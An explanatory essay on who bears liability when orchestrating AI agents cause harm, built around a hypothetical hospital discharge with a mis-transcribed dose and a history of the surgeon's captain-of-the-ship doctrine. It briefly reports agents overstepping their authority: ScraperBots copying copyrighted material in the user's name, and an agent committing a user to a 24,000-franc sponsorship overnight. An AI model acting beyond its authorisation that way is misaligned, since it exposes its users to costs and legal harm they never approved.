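# Allocating responsibility for harms caused by orchestrating AI agents

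## How orchestrating agents share out work, and how the law assigns loss

An orchestrating agent, or orchestrator, is an AI program that takes a goal from a person, divides it into tasks and assigns them to other programs or people. A software company might use one to find a fault in its code, and a hospital might use one to arrange a patient's discharge. Several firms and people usually contribute to the result, so an early mistake can go through many stages of work before it hurts anyone, and it may then be unclear who should pay. Courts have long had rules for harm from shared work. Many of those rules developed in hospitals, where the coordinator was a surgeon, and it is an open question how well they work when the coordinator is software.

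### From a goal to an action

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how ordinary software turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the outcome back to the model as new text. The agent runs in a loop in which it plans a step, acts and observes the result. "Plans" is shorthand for output that would count as planning if a human produced it.

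An orchestrator adds delegation to this loop. The user types in a goal, and the model drafts a list of tasks and their order, with some running in parallel. For each task, the orchestrator picks a tool (which does one fixed job, such as a calendar or a database), a subagent (another agent with its own loop) or a tasker (a person who takes the job from the software). *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes narrow tasks with strict instructions from open-ended ones, where a subagent may pass parts of the task to its own subagents. When that happens, the first orchestrator may never receive information about who did the work.

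When results come back up the chain, an orchestrator can compare them with an independent record, check only that every field is filled in, or use them unchecked. Tomašev and colleagues propose that orchestrators keep splitting a task until each piece has a result that can be verified. This is easy enough for computer code, which can be tested, but harder for a summary of a patient's condition. They say existing systems mostly rely on simple rules of thumb. They worry about long chains in which every agent carries out any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety filter. Each agent then becomes an "unthinking router", and a small error at the top reaches the bottom uncorrected.

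The chain ends with an action in the world, such as sending an email, making a payment or a nurse visiting a patient's home. These actions range from easy to impossible to undo. For high-stakes fields such as healthcare, Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent's access to records and systems last only as long as the task, and that a human approve the riskier steps. They also recommend that an orchestrator give a subagent only the part of its own access that the subagent needs.

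### A discharge that goes wrong

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's orchestrator to arrange a patient's discharge. The orchestrator plans a medicine list, a home visit from a nurse, a follow-up appointment and a letter to the family doctor. It assigns the medicine list to a subagent that the hospital rents from an outside vendor. The patient's chart gives a dose of 0.5 milligrams, but the subagent writes 5. The orchestrator's plan has no step for checking the list against the chart, so the wrong dose goes into the instructions for the home visit. The nurse gives the injection as written. The patient suffers a lasting injury, and the total loss, including care, lost earnings and pain, is $1,000,000.

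Everyone involved can point to somebody else who might have caught the error.

Hospitals already run systems similar to the hypothetical one. *UPMC Expands AI-Native Transitional Care Management Model to 18 Hospitals* (Pennic, 2026) describes a programme at UPMC, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, that was live in 10 hospitals in August 2026 and due in eight more that September. AI agents from an outside firm, Andor Health, contact every enrolled patient within 48 hours of returning home, run a first check of symptoms and refer worrying cases to human care coordinators. This is a more limited job than writing out doses. UPMC's arrangement also makes a single partner accountable for the software, the clinical visits and regulatory compliance, whereas the hypothetical hospital assembled its system from several suppliers.

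### Who can see what, and who can change it

The hospital in the example is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The developer is the company that built the underlying model or agent.

| Party | In the example | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The doctor | The request and whatever comes back | The goal, and whether to read the result before it goes out |
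| Deployer | The hospital | Its own records, and the orchestrator's logs if it keeps them | Permissions, checks, choice of suppliers |
| Developer | The model company | Separate requests to its model | Training and built-in safeguards |
| Supplier of the subagent | The outside vendor | The task its subagent received | The subagent's design and testing |
| Tasker | The visiting nurse | The instructions and the patient | Whether to give the dose or query it |
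| Victim | The patient | Very little | Very little |

The developer sees less than an outsider might expect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admits in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session. A developer in that position might process the requests for the medicine list and the nurse's visit without being able to tell that they concerned the same patient.

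How much the hospital can see and stop depends on the product it bought. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agent products and found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit.

Work is harder to trace when it passes to outside suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A has an agreement with B, and B has one with C, but A may have no right to inspect C, and B may keep C's identity confidential. The researchers propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report, which is only as reliable as B's checking. If the orchestrator in the earlier hospital example had signed such a report, it would have recorded the medicine list as complete even though the list contained the wrong dose. Decisions also become harder to follow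 as the number of agents grows. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed by Farrar (2026) for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a single task spread over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

The nurse is the last person able to stop the injection. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. The orchestrator would then be responsible for accepting the subagent's figure, and the nurse for accepting the orchestrator's. But Burgess is tracing causes, and places ultimate responsibility for an agent on its owner. Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human with little real control is in the chain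 mainly to absorb liability. Which description fits the nurse depends on whether 5 milligrams of the drug would have looked odd to a competent nurse who couldn't see the chart.

### How common such agents are

AI agents are now common in large firms. In Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui's *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Far fewer firms appear to run orchestrators in the full sense. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found in mid-2026 that few had set out to build systems of connected agents. The exception was coding, where commercial products start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

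It is less clear how much agents are allowed to do unaided. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that use its models, and estimated that 73% had some human involvement and only 0.8% were irreversible. Almost half of those actions were software engineering, so the averages are a weak guide to the risks in a hospital. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Firms seem unsettled about how much autonomy to allow. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of surveyed firms with autonomous agents let some changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% a month earlier, and a drop that steep may partly reflect a different mix of respondents.

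### What the patient has to prove

The injured patient will probably rely on tort law, which compensates people for wrongs that do not depend on a contract. By default, a loss stays with the person who suffers it unless there is a legal reason to move it to someone else. The patient therefore bears the whole $1,000,000 until they establish such a reason.

Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the usual reason. In the United States the patient must show that four things are more likely true than not:

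- the defendant owed the patient a duty of care;
- the defendant breached it by taking less than reasonable care;
- the breach caused the injury;
- the patient suffered damage.

Applying the second item to the discharge means asking whether the vendor tested its subagent on doses, whether it was reasonable for the hospital to run an orchestrator with no step that compares a medicine list with the chart, and whether the nurse should have telephoned someone. A claim by the patient that the subagent itself was careless would fail, because software owes no duties.

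Causation has two parts. Lawyers often test the first, factual causation, by asking whether the injury would have happened "but for" the breach. In a chain of delegation, several parties' breaches can each meet this test. A correct figure from the subagent, a comparison with the chart, or a phone call from the nurse would each have prevented the overdose. The test therefore rules out some parties but doesn't narrow the rest to one. The second part, proximate cause, requires the harm to be connected closely enough to the breach that it is fair to hold the defendant liable. Injury from a tenfold overdose is the kind of harm one would expect from a careless dosing system, so the patient should have little trouble proving this part.

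Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relation between them. Employers, the standard case, are liable for their employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if they chose and trained those employees well. If a nurse is negligent, for example, both the nurse and the employer owe damages. The rule does not usually cover the negligence of independent contractors. It also requires a wrong by the subordinate, which makes it awkward to apply when the coordinator is a program instead of a person who could be found negligent.

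Under strict liability, the patient does not have to show that anyone was careless. Since the 1960s, American courts have held sellers of defective products liable for injuries the defects cause, even if the seller took every possible care. But courts have hesitated to treat healthcare software as a product, so the patient cannot count on strict liability.

Contracts also allocate loss, mainly among the firms. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the chain of agreements, so that A claims from B and B claims from C. They would add liability firebreaks, points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything downstream or stop and ask for fresh authority. Such terms can settle whether the hospital or the vendor finally bears the loss. But the patient has no agreement with the vendor, and an agent's promise to accept liability is worth something only if a solvent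 firm backs it.

### Liability without blame

Legal liability is a duty to pay, while moral blame is a judgment that someone deserves reproach. A party can bear either without the other. A home-care agency may owe damages for one lapse by a nurse it chose well and trained properly, even though the agency did nothing blameworthy. A vendor that never tested its subagent deserves blame even if, by luck, no patient is harmed and it therefore owes no compensation.

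Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues draw on an old example of this practical approach to law. According to Farrar, medieval English law left most domestic dogs alone, controlled dangerous ones through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed. These categories served to manage risk and settle who answered for an animal, without implying anything about its character. The Harvard group would sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. They class a system that helps prioritise emergency patients as a "pit bull", because it is dangerous but has an owner whom the patient can sue. The discharge orchestrator would presumably fall into the same category.

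An owner is necessary because software is not a legal person. Unlike a company, an orchestrator cannot own property, sign contracts in its own name or be ordered by a court to pay. Burgess writes that the law currently connects agency with human beings and treats automated systems as stand-ins for human intentions. Burgess can imagine the law coming to treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals. Even then, a judgment against an agent would not help the patient much unless the agent had money. It would not deter the agent either because, as Reid and colleagues note, deterrents such as dismissal and legal liability do not apply to agents. The $1,000,000 must come from the doctor, the nurse, one of the firms or an insurer, or the patient will not be compensated.

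### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Courts faced a similar arrangement in surgery long before software agents existed. A surgeon coordinates an anaesthetist, nurses and technicians, some of whom have skills the surgeon lacks and some of whom work for a different employer. Because the patient is unconscious, someone who wakes up injured doesn't know who caused the injury and depends on records that the possible defendants wrote. The discharged patient, though awake, is hardly better placed, because the decimal point moved inside a system that the patient never saw.

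American courts first handled this problem with the captain-of-the-ship doctrine, which made the surgeon liable for the negligence of everyone assisting in the operating room. They later moved towards individual fault and the hospital's own duties. Lawyers can therefore study how several rules affected patients, doctors and insurers over many decades, which nobody can yet do for AI agents. The comparison between surgical teams and AI agents is weakest for the team's leader, because the surgeon had a licence to lose and usually an insurer to pay claims, and the orchestrator has neither.

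## The surgeon answerable for the whole operating room

American courts held surgeons liable for their assistants' mistakes before anyone compared a surgeon to a ship's captain. In Armstrong v. Wallace, a 1935 California case, a sponge was left inside a patient after a caesarean. The judges would not excuse the surgeon merely because nurses customarily counted the sponges. According to Healio (2014), they held that he had "the power and, therefore, the duty" to have the count made. A Pennsylvania court made the comparison with a captain in 1949, in a case that later judges cited for much more than it decided.

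### An intern with a syringe

Mrs McConnell hired an obstetrician for $200 to deliver her child by caesarean and care for the baby until the family doctor took over. The obstetrician chose the Jewish Hospital in Philadelphia, a charity where he was one of the chiefs of the obstetrical staff. The day before the operation, he sent word that a particular intern employed by the hospital was to assist him and look after the baby.

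During the operation the mother bled heavily. The obstetrician handed the newborn to the intern, who was to tie the cord and put silver nitrate in the baby's eyes, which state rules required to prevent infection. Silver nitrate is caustic, and the proper dose was a drop or two in each eye, followed by a prompt rinse. According to a nurse in the room, the intern filled a syringe and squirted it once into the left eye and twice into the right. He had not rinsed them, she said, when she left five or ten minutes later. The girl lost her right eye, and her left was permanently scarred.

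Her father sued the obstetrician without alleging that he had done anything wrong. The family accepted that he had operated well. The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury, so the appeal, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), came down to whether the intern had been the obstetrician's servant for those few minutes. The judges took four principles from the law of agency, which governs when one person acts for another:

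- A person is someone's servant if that someone has the right to control both the work and the manner of doing it.
- An employer can lend a servant to somebody else. The servant then works for whoever directs the particular job, and may be the borrower's servant for some acts and the regular employer's for others. This is the borrowed-servant rule.
- One person can serve two masters in a single act, provided that serving one does not mean abandoning the other.
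- If the evidence about who was in control supports more than one answer, a jury decides.

The obstetrician's own testimony did him the most harm. A lawyer asked whether everyone in the operating room had been subject to his orders. He answered "Sure", and the majority accepted this. They wrote that until the surgeon leaves the room, he is in the same complete charge of his assistants "as is the captain of a ship over all on board". They thought an unconscious patient needed somebody to have that much control, and it made no difference whether he actually used it.

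The majority's rule stops applying when the operation is over, and nurses and interns who then look after the patient on the ward serve the hospital alone. The majority did not regard the rule as new. They cited decisions from Oklahoma, Louisiana and California that had already treated hospital nurses as the surgeon's servants during an operation.

The obstetrician objected that the hospital had supplied the intern just as it had supplied the silver nitrate. The majority thought the intern obviously differed from "mere mechanical implements or medicines" because the intern came under the surgeon's orders. The distinction is sensible enough, but it is awkward that, on this reasoning, the child would have had no claim against the obstetrician if the same injury had happened because the hospital mixed the solution too strong and the intern used it correctly.

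The court sent the case back without holding the obstetrician liable, so that a jury could decide whether he had been the intern's master at the time.

### The defendant nobody could sue

One judge dissented, and thought the talk of lending was a fiction. The obstetrician had not hired or paid the intern, could not dismiss him, and had not really chosen him, since the intern was just the one on duty in a rotation that state law required of trainee doctors. The judge thought the patient had made two contracts, one with the surgeon for surgery and one with the hospital for its facilities and staff, and that the intern came under the hospital's. The judge also saw no natural limit to the surgeon's responsibility under this reasoning. If a promise to care for mother and child turned hospital staff into the surgeon's servants, the surgeon would have to answer for the ambulance driver and the elevator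 operators, and perhaps inspect the elevators.

The majority had an answer to the point about elevators, because they relied on control as well as the contract, and obstetricians do not direct ambulance drivers. The point about choice is harder to answer, because a surgeon who has to take whichever intern is on duty cannot protect himself by choosing a good one.

The dissent also mentioned that Pennsylvania did not allow people to sue charities for their employees' negligence, which probably explains the decision. The girl had no claim against the hospital, and although she could have sued the intern, trainee doctors earned little. The majority came close to giving this explanation when they warned that, without the surgeon's liability, the law "would fail in large measure to afford a means of redress". The law professor Arthur Leff made the general point in *Medical Devices and Paramedical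 Personnel*, written in the late 1960s, that machines never have any money and medical helpers hardly ever do, so judges are under constant pressure to find a legal theory that makes someone who can pay liable.

### How a finding became a presumption

Who controls an assistant is a question of fact, and the obstetrician in McConnell had more or less answered it in his testimony. Some later courts instead assumed as a matter of law that a blameless surgeon controlled everyone in the room. Blumenreich, in *Captain of the Ship* (1993), reserves the doctrine's name for these few cases. He blames judges, because the assumption spared them from examining the facts, and surgeons, because they liked to think of themselves as captains and were unwilling to admit under oath that parts of the operating room were beyond their control.

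Blumenreich had a reason to call the doctrine a mistake, because he was general counsel to the American Association of Nurse Anesthetists, whose members could lose work if surgeons feared being held liable for the nurses' errors. But a judge without that interest read the history in much the same way. In *Franklin v. Gupta*, a Maryland appeal, Wilner (1990) concluded that most supposed captain-of-the-ship cases rested either on evidence of real control or on the surgeon's own negligence, and that the simile in McConnell had received more attention than the holding. Wilner quotes a Texas court that blamed the trouble on phrase-making, citing Justice Felix Frankfurter's remark that a phrase's "felicity leads to its lazy repetition", after which lawyers treat it as a formula.

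The Pennsylvania court had meanwhile loosened the idea of control in *Yorston v. Pennell* (1959). A construction worker arrived at a Philadelphia hospital with a nail in his leg and a note in his wallet saying that he must never have penicillin. He showed the note to a medical student working as a junior intern, who left the allergy out of the patient's written history. The student remembered it once the patient was in the operating room, but he was not properly dressed to go in, so he called the nurse anaesthetist to the door and asked her to add it to the chart. The chart produced at trial mentioned the allergy, but nobody could show who had written it or when. The resident who took out the nail ordered 600,000 units of penicillin every four hours. Eight days after the operation the patient had a stroke, with severe physical and personality changes.

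The hospital was again an immune charity, and the patient dropped it from the suit. That left Dr Pennell, the staff surgeon who had approved the operation and allowed the resident to perform it. The majority upheld the verdict against him, reasoning that the resident was his agent and the student a sub-agent, so the law would treat Pennell as knowing what the student knew. His right to control was enough, whether or not he had exercised it. Information had been lost somewhere between the patient, the student, the nurse and the chart, much as the decimal point moved in the hypothetical discharge, and the court held the person at the top of the chain liable.

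Justice Benjamin Jones dissented. The mistake was in a routine history that a hospital employee had taken before surgery, not in how anyone performed the operation. He accused the majority of turning the operating room into "a combat information center", where hospital staff could pass their earlier errors on to the surgeon.

Two years later, Bok (1961) gave control its widest reading in *Rockwell v. Kaplan*. Dr Kaplan was to remove a bursa, a small fluid-filled sac, from a patient's right arm. In a separate room beforehand, the hospital's anaesthesia team injected a drug into or around an artery in the left arm. The chief anaesthesiologist, Dr Stone, decided not to tell Kaplan, and the patient eventually lost the arm. Kaplan testified that if he told the anaesthetist to stop, "I think he would have to". Bok treated this as strong evidence that Stone had been Kaplan's agent for the anaesthesia.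 Bok also thought that the jury could find Kaplan careless for failing to notice the state of the arm, so the verdict did not depend on agency alone. But the reasoning is weak as an account of control, because a person who does not know that anything has gone wrong has no reason to use a power to stop it.

Jones dissented again, but he wrote for the majority in *Collins v. Hand* (Jones, 1968). A psychiatrist, Dr Hand, had sent a woman in her seventies to a private hospital for electroshock treatment. Both her hip sockets broke during the second session, and a jury awarded her $40,000 against him. The court reversed. It found no proof that the hospital's shock team had been careless, and added that Hand would not have been liable even if it had been. He had ordered the treatment and could end it, but he had not given electroshock himself since about 1946, did not choose the team and was not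 in the room. The court reasoned that anyone who hires a specialist has to say what job they want done, and that saying so does not amount to controlling how the specialist does it.

This is hard to reconcile with Rockwell, where the power to choose a general anaesthetic and to stop it counted heavily against the surgeon. Jones distinguished Rockwell because it involved an operating surgeon and an anaesthetised patient. Those facts are a reason for wanting somebody to protect the patient, but they do not explain how Kaplan controlled a needle in another room.

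### Why most courts gave it up

The doctrine lost much of its purpose once states began to let patients sue charitable hospitals. In 1971 the Pennsylvania court itself said this change should end any willingness to call a surgeon a captain just to compensate the patient. Other judges doubted that the description had ever been accurate, and the facts of Franklin v. Gupta suggest why.

A Baltimore hospital assigned an anaesthesiologist, Dr Lee, and a nurse anaesthetist to a man who needed wrist surgery. The patient weighed 295 pounds and had asthma and emphysema, which made any anaesthetic risky. Lee was also scheduled for another operation at the same time. He went to that one without leaving notes, and the nurse chose the drugs and doses alone. When the patient's hand did not go completely numb, the surgeon, Dr Gupta, insisted on a general anaesthetic. The nurse thought a surgeon did not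 know enough about anaesthesia to judge, and left to consult Lee. While the nurse was away, the patient turned blue and his heart stopped for between ten seconds and two minutes. Staff revived him, and Lee told Gupta to cancel the operation.

The jury cleared Gupta and awarded $375,000 against Lee, the nurse and the hospital. The patient appealed, partly because he wanted the jury to be told that Gupta was captain of the ship. Wilner found no evidence that Gupta had supervised Lee or the nurse, or had the power to. Because patients could now sue hospitals, Wilner saw no need to extend surgeons' liability "simply to create a fund for victims of malpractice", and thought the ordinary borrowed-servant rule was enough. Under that rule, a surgeon who actually has the right to direct the details of an assistant's work is still liable for that assistant.

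*Lewis v. Physicians Insurance Co. of Wisconsin* (Wilcox, 2001) is a harder test because the gap had not closed completely in Wisconsin. Two nurses counted the sponges four times during a gallbladder operation in 1993, but a sponge stayed in the patient's abdomen until a second operation. The patient put his loss at $150,000, but the hospital belonged to the county, and a statute capped its liability at $50,000. He sought the rest from the surgeon, though he agreed that the surgeon had not been negligent.

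Wilcox acknowledged that the outcome was harsh, since it left the patient without $100,000, but refused to revive the doctrine just to find money for patients. Wilcox reasoned that hospitals were better placed than surgeons to prevent their employees' mistakes and to insure against them. Wilcox also reasoned that the legislature had chosen the cap, and that doctors who had to pay the damages above it would move to private hospitals. The opinion listed nine other states whose courts had rejected or narrowed the doctrine, among them Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

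Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but warned against reading it too broadly. The agreed facts did not cover whether the surgeon had supervised the nurses, and on different facts he might well have been liable. Abrahamson also thought a hospital's own procedures should not settle the question. A rule that assigns the count to the nurses is evidence of what hospitals usually do, which may not be careful enough.

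### Where it survives

In Colorado the doctrine, which had once given patients a defendant who could pay, has worked against them. *‘Captain of the ship’ doctrine*, by the physician S.Y. Tan in MDedge, describes Krane, in which a woman sued a hospital over her husband's death. The court said that even if the negligence of a nurse employed by the hospital had caused the death, the doctrine would bar recovery from the hospital, because the surgeon was liable for everyone in the operating room. McConnell did not require this result. In that case, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania said that an intern could serve the surgeon and the hospital at the same time, which would leave both liable wherever the hospital has no immunity.

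California courts have preserved the doctrine mainly through cases about surgical sponges, though judges there disagree about it. *Truhitte v. French Hospital* (Hanson, 1982) concerned a woman who had a large sponge in her abdomen for more than two years after surgery and needed two further operations. The court doubted that the doctrine had a future, because hospitals by then hired, trained and supervised their own nurses and wrote the procedures, which made it unrealistic to say that the surgeon controlled everything in the room.

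Doi Todd (2006) disagreed in *Baumgardner v. Yusuf*, also reported as *Fields v. Yusuf*. Dr Yusuf had operated twice in two days on the right leg of a 75-year-old woman who had already lost her left. During the second operation the staff recorded only one sponge count, although experts for both sides said two were usual. A sponge was left behind her knee, the wound became infected, and Yusuf had to amputate the leg. The hospital settled. Yusuf told the jury that counting was the nurses' job under the hospital's protocol and that they had told him the count was correct. The jury found him not negligent.

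Doi Todd's court overturned that verdict because the trial judge had left out instructions the patient was entitled to, including one on nondelegable duty. Under that duty, a surgeon may leave the counting to nurses but remains responsible for getting the sponges out. Yusuf could still defend himself by explaining how he had reasonably overlooked this sponge, but not just by saying that surgeons rely on nurses to count.

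The jury should also have heard about the captain-of-the-ship doctrine. Doi Todd accepted that Yusuf might not have controlled how the nurses counted, but Yusuf decided when to close the wound and so had the authority to order a count first. This test is looser than the one in McConnell, which required control over the manner of the work as well as the work itself. California courts do not usually hold surgeons liable for anaesthesiologists, however, because they work independently. Doi Todd justified the doctrine on the ground that a helpless patient expects the surgeon to look out for her. The court also considered itself bound by the state's supreme court, which had approved the doctrine in 1936.

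The Wisconsin and California judges reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of error. LSU Law's *Hospital Employees*, a legal text for health workers, supports the Wisconsin view and lists the sponge count among the tasks the hospital controls even inside the operating room.

California's jury instruction is now closer to Doi Todd's view. In 2006 it made surgeons responsible for nurses if the surgeons had "direct control over how they perform their duties", which Doi Todd thought too narrow. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 510. Derivative Liability of Surgeon* (2023) covers anyone "under the surgeon's supervision and control and actively participating during an operation". The council acknowledges in its notes that courts disagree about whether the doctrine is still good law. The requirement of active participation also prevents outside firms from using the doctrine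 to shift liability to the surgeon. In *Thomas v. Intermedics Orthopedics, Inc*, Johnson (1996) rejected a prosthesis supplier's attempt to rely on a captain-of-the-ship instruction after a jury had found the supplier 50% responsible for a patient's injuries.

### Whether one person can check everyone

One argument for the doctrine does not depend on who has money. A person who must pay for anybody's careless mistake in the room has a reason to check on everybody, which an unconscious patient cannot do. Blumenreich, who criticizes the doctrine, reports a general version of this argument from the torts scholar William Prosser, that employers who have to pay for their employees' negligence may hire more carefully and take more precautions.

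The argument fits Yusuf's case well, because asking for a second count takes very little time and the surgeon decides when to close. The jury cleared Yusuf after hearing an expert say that surgeons routinely depend on nurses to keep track of sponges, even though skipping an obvious check might seem careless under ordinary negligence law. If a whole profession is used to leaving a check to others, negligence law may give its members little reason to change, and a rule that gives less weight to custom could give them a stronger one.

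It fits McConnell badly. The obstetrician was packing the mother's uterus with gauze to stop a haemorrhage while the intern was at the side table with the syringe. He could hardly have left her to check the dose, however much he stood to pay. In a 1972 case that Wilner quotes, Oregon's supreme court similarly said that a surgeon in an operating room full of hospital equipment cannot directly supervise the machines and the people running them while giving the surgery the attention the patient has a right to expect. In his Rockwell dissent, Jones pointed out that a surgeon who has scrubbed cannot even handle the anaesthesia record, because it is not sterile. In Franklin, the surgeon did try to overrule the anaesthetist but failed.

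Surgeons also lack most of the powers that make an employer's liability useful. An employer can train staff and dismiss the bad ones. A surgeon who expects to be held liable for the mistakes of a hospital's nurses can operate somewhere else, as Wilcox feared, or delegate less. Leff regarded the reluctance to delegate as a real drawback. Doctors' time is scarce, and assistants and machines do some jobs as well as doctors or better, so a rule that discourages delegation may leave patients worse off.

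So the argument is persuasive for checks that the person in charge can easily order at a time they choose, but not for skilled work that a specialist does out of the surgeon's sight. California takes roughly this position, holding surgeons liable for assisting nurses but generally not for anaesthesiologists. We can only guess how much extra checking the liability produces. Neither Wilcox nor Doi Todd offered figures on whether surgeons who have to pay for miscounts leave fewer sponges behind.

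All of these cases concerned human assistants, but Leff imagined an operating room that also had an anaesthesia machine connected to a university's central computer. The computer received the patient's vital signs and adjusted the anaesthetic automatically, though the anaesthesiologist could take over at any time. Because the hospital supplied the machine, it would presumably count as a mechanical implement under McConnell, and the surgeon would not be liable for it. But the machine did part of the work of Dr Stone's team in Rockwell, where the surgeon's power to say stop helped to make him liable.

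## Who is in control when an AI directs the work

The machine Leff imagined adjusted one drug while an anaesthesiologist stood by. The orchestrator in the hypothetical discharge did more of what a surgeon does, since it decided what had to happen, who would do it and in what order. To decide whether a surgeon was responsible for an assistant's actions, courts looked for the right to control both the work and the manner of doing it, and some also counted the mere power to stop the work as control. Under both versions of this test, the orchestrator was fairly clearly in control of the discharge.

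### What each party could direct and stop

The doctor set the goal and little else. Nobody consulted the doctor about the vendor, the order of the tasks or the wording of the nurse's instructions, so the doctor controlled what was to be done but not how. If the hospital's screen displayed the medicine list before it went out, the doctor could have stopped it, and the judges in Rockwell would have given that power some weight. But Collins v. Hand is probably the closer match. In that case, a doctor who had ordered a treatment was not held responsible for the team that gave it. A doctor who sees a finished list without the chart also has little reason to stop it.

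The hospital had much more control, but it had used most of it months earlier, when it picked the vendor, let the orchestrator send instructions to a nurse without anyone's approval, and left out a step comparing each dose with the chart. It could probably have paused the agent too, since most agent products allow this, but nobody at the hospital was watching when 0.5 became 5. Unlike a surgeon directing people in the same room, the hospital exercised its control through settings, so the patient's complaint against it has to be about those settings and not simply about the dose.

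The developer's training influenced how the model breaks up a goal and when it stops to ask for help. The developer could also have ended the hospital's access to the model. But it could not have intervened in this discharge if, like Anthropic, it cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests.

That leaves the orchestrator, which selected the subagent, wrote its task, passed the wrong figure to the nurse and could have stopped at any point before the injection. If a human discharge coordinator had done the same things, a court would readily have found that the coordinator was in charge of the list. If it also found the coordinator careless, the hospital would have paid as the employer.

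### A servant who cannot be negligent

This last step fails with software because vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer, such as the intern in McConnell, and a program that owes no duty of care cannot be one. As O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) write in *Law-Following AI*, the legal system "always aims its commands at human beings".

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example of this with an orchestrator. A user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot sets up several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue CreatorBot or the ScraperBots. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, did not know about the copying and had no practical way to supervise it, so the usual grounds for holding the user indirectly liable fail too. Copyright has its own rules on indirect liability, so the example does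 not transfer exactly to an injured patient, but the doctor's request was just as innocuous as the user's.

The gap is narrower than it first appears, because the patient can still sue the hospital for carelessly leaving out the dose check. The law struggles when every human involved took reasonable care and the software still got it wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. As Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Matthias thought that manufacturers could not fairly be held responsible for machines whose behaviour they could not foresee or control.

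One reply is that Matthias described foresight too narrowly. Anyone who lets a language model write out doses can expect some wrong ones, even if nobody could have predicted that this subagent would move this decimal point. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, attributes a version of this reply to the legal scholar Anat Lior. Yao accepts that the reply helps establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but thinks it does not show how to divide the fault among several parties.

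It also doesn't help a patient whose hospital foresaw wrong doses and installed a sensible check that missed one. A human coordinator who copied 0.5 as 5 might well have been negligent, and the hospital would then have had to compensate the patient however good its procedures were. A hospital that replaces the coordinator with a program avoids that liability, even though the same error can still happen.

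Roman law dealt with a similar problem. It treated enslaved people as property without legal standing, but Mukherjee and Chang point out that creditors could still sue the master over business an enslaved person had done. A master who had ordered the deal owed the full amount. Otherwise, the master owed only up to the value of a fund set aside for the enslaved person to manage. Several current proposals likewise try to hold the people behind an AI agent responsible, while one would let a patient sue the agent itself.

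### Reaching the people behind the software

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the common law of agency, under which one person acts on another's behalf and subject to that person's control. Kolt's example is a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and a few months to earn $1 million through online retail. The instruction leaves important questions open, such as which platforms the agent may use, when it must report back and whether it may delegate parts of the job. Courts have long dealt with such questions about human agents. Economists study them as principal-agent problems, in which the person doing the work knows more than the person who wants it done.

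For the discharge, the most useful part of agency law is the rule on delegation. A human agent generally needs the principal's authority to appoint somebody else, so the patient's lawyer could fairly ask who authorised the orchestrator to send a medicine list to an outside vendor. But the analogy doesn't determine who pays. Agency, as normally defined, requires the agent's consent, which is hard to apply to a program. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human can match, and concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure. Agency law seems more useful for designing permissions than for deciding the patient's claim for damages.

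Mukherjee and Chang would use the agent's behaviour as evidence about the humans who built and ran it. A court would treat the agent's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. It would place these proxies on a graph that connects the agent to its developers, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable legal fiction" because the court briefly pretends that the agent has something like intent, then looks past it to the choices people made. In the discharge, the missing comparison with the chart would be a flaw in the safeguards, and the court would use the graph to trace it to whoever configured the orchestrator without that check.

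The proxy for care is the most convincing of these, since people design safeguards and a court can compare them with what other firms install. The proxy for foresight seems weaker. A model might assign "5 milligrams" a low probability and output it anyway, but that would not show that anyone at the hospital foresaw the error. And because the whole approach still depends on human fault, it presumably leaves the patient with nothing when every human took care.

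Yao makes the most direct attempt to apply the control test, arguing that a user who gives an agent a goal controls the "what" while the agent controls the "how". This resembles hiring an independent contractor, whose negligence the hirer is not usually liable for. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access to an event should not authorise a five-figure commitment, and that liability may fall on whichever firm let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

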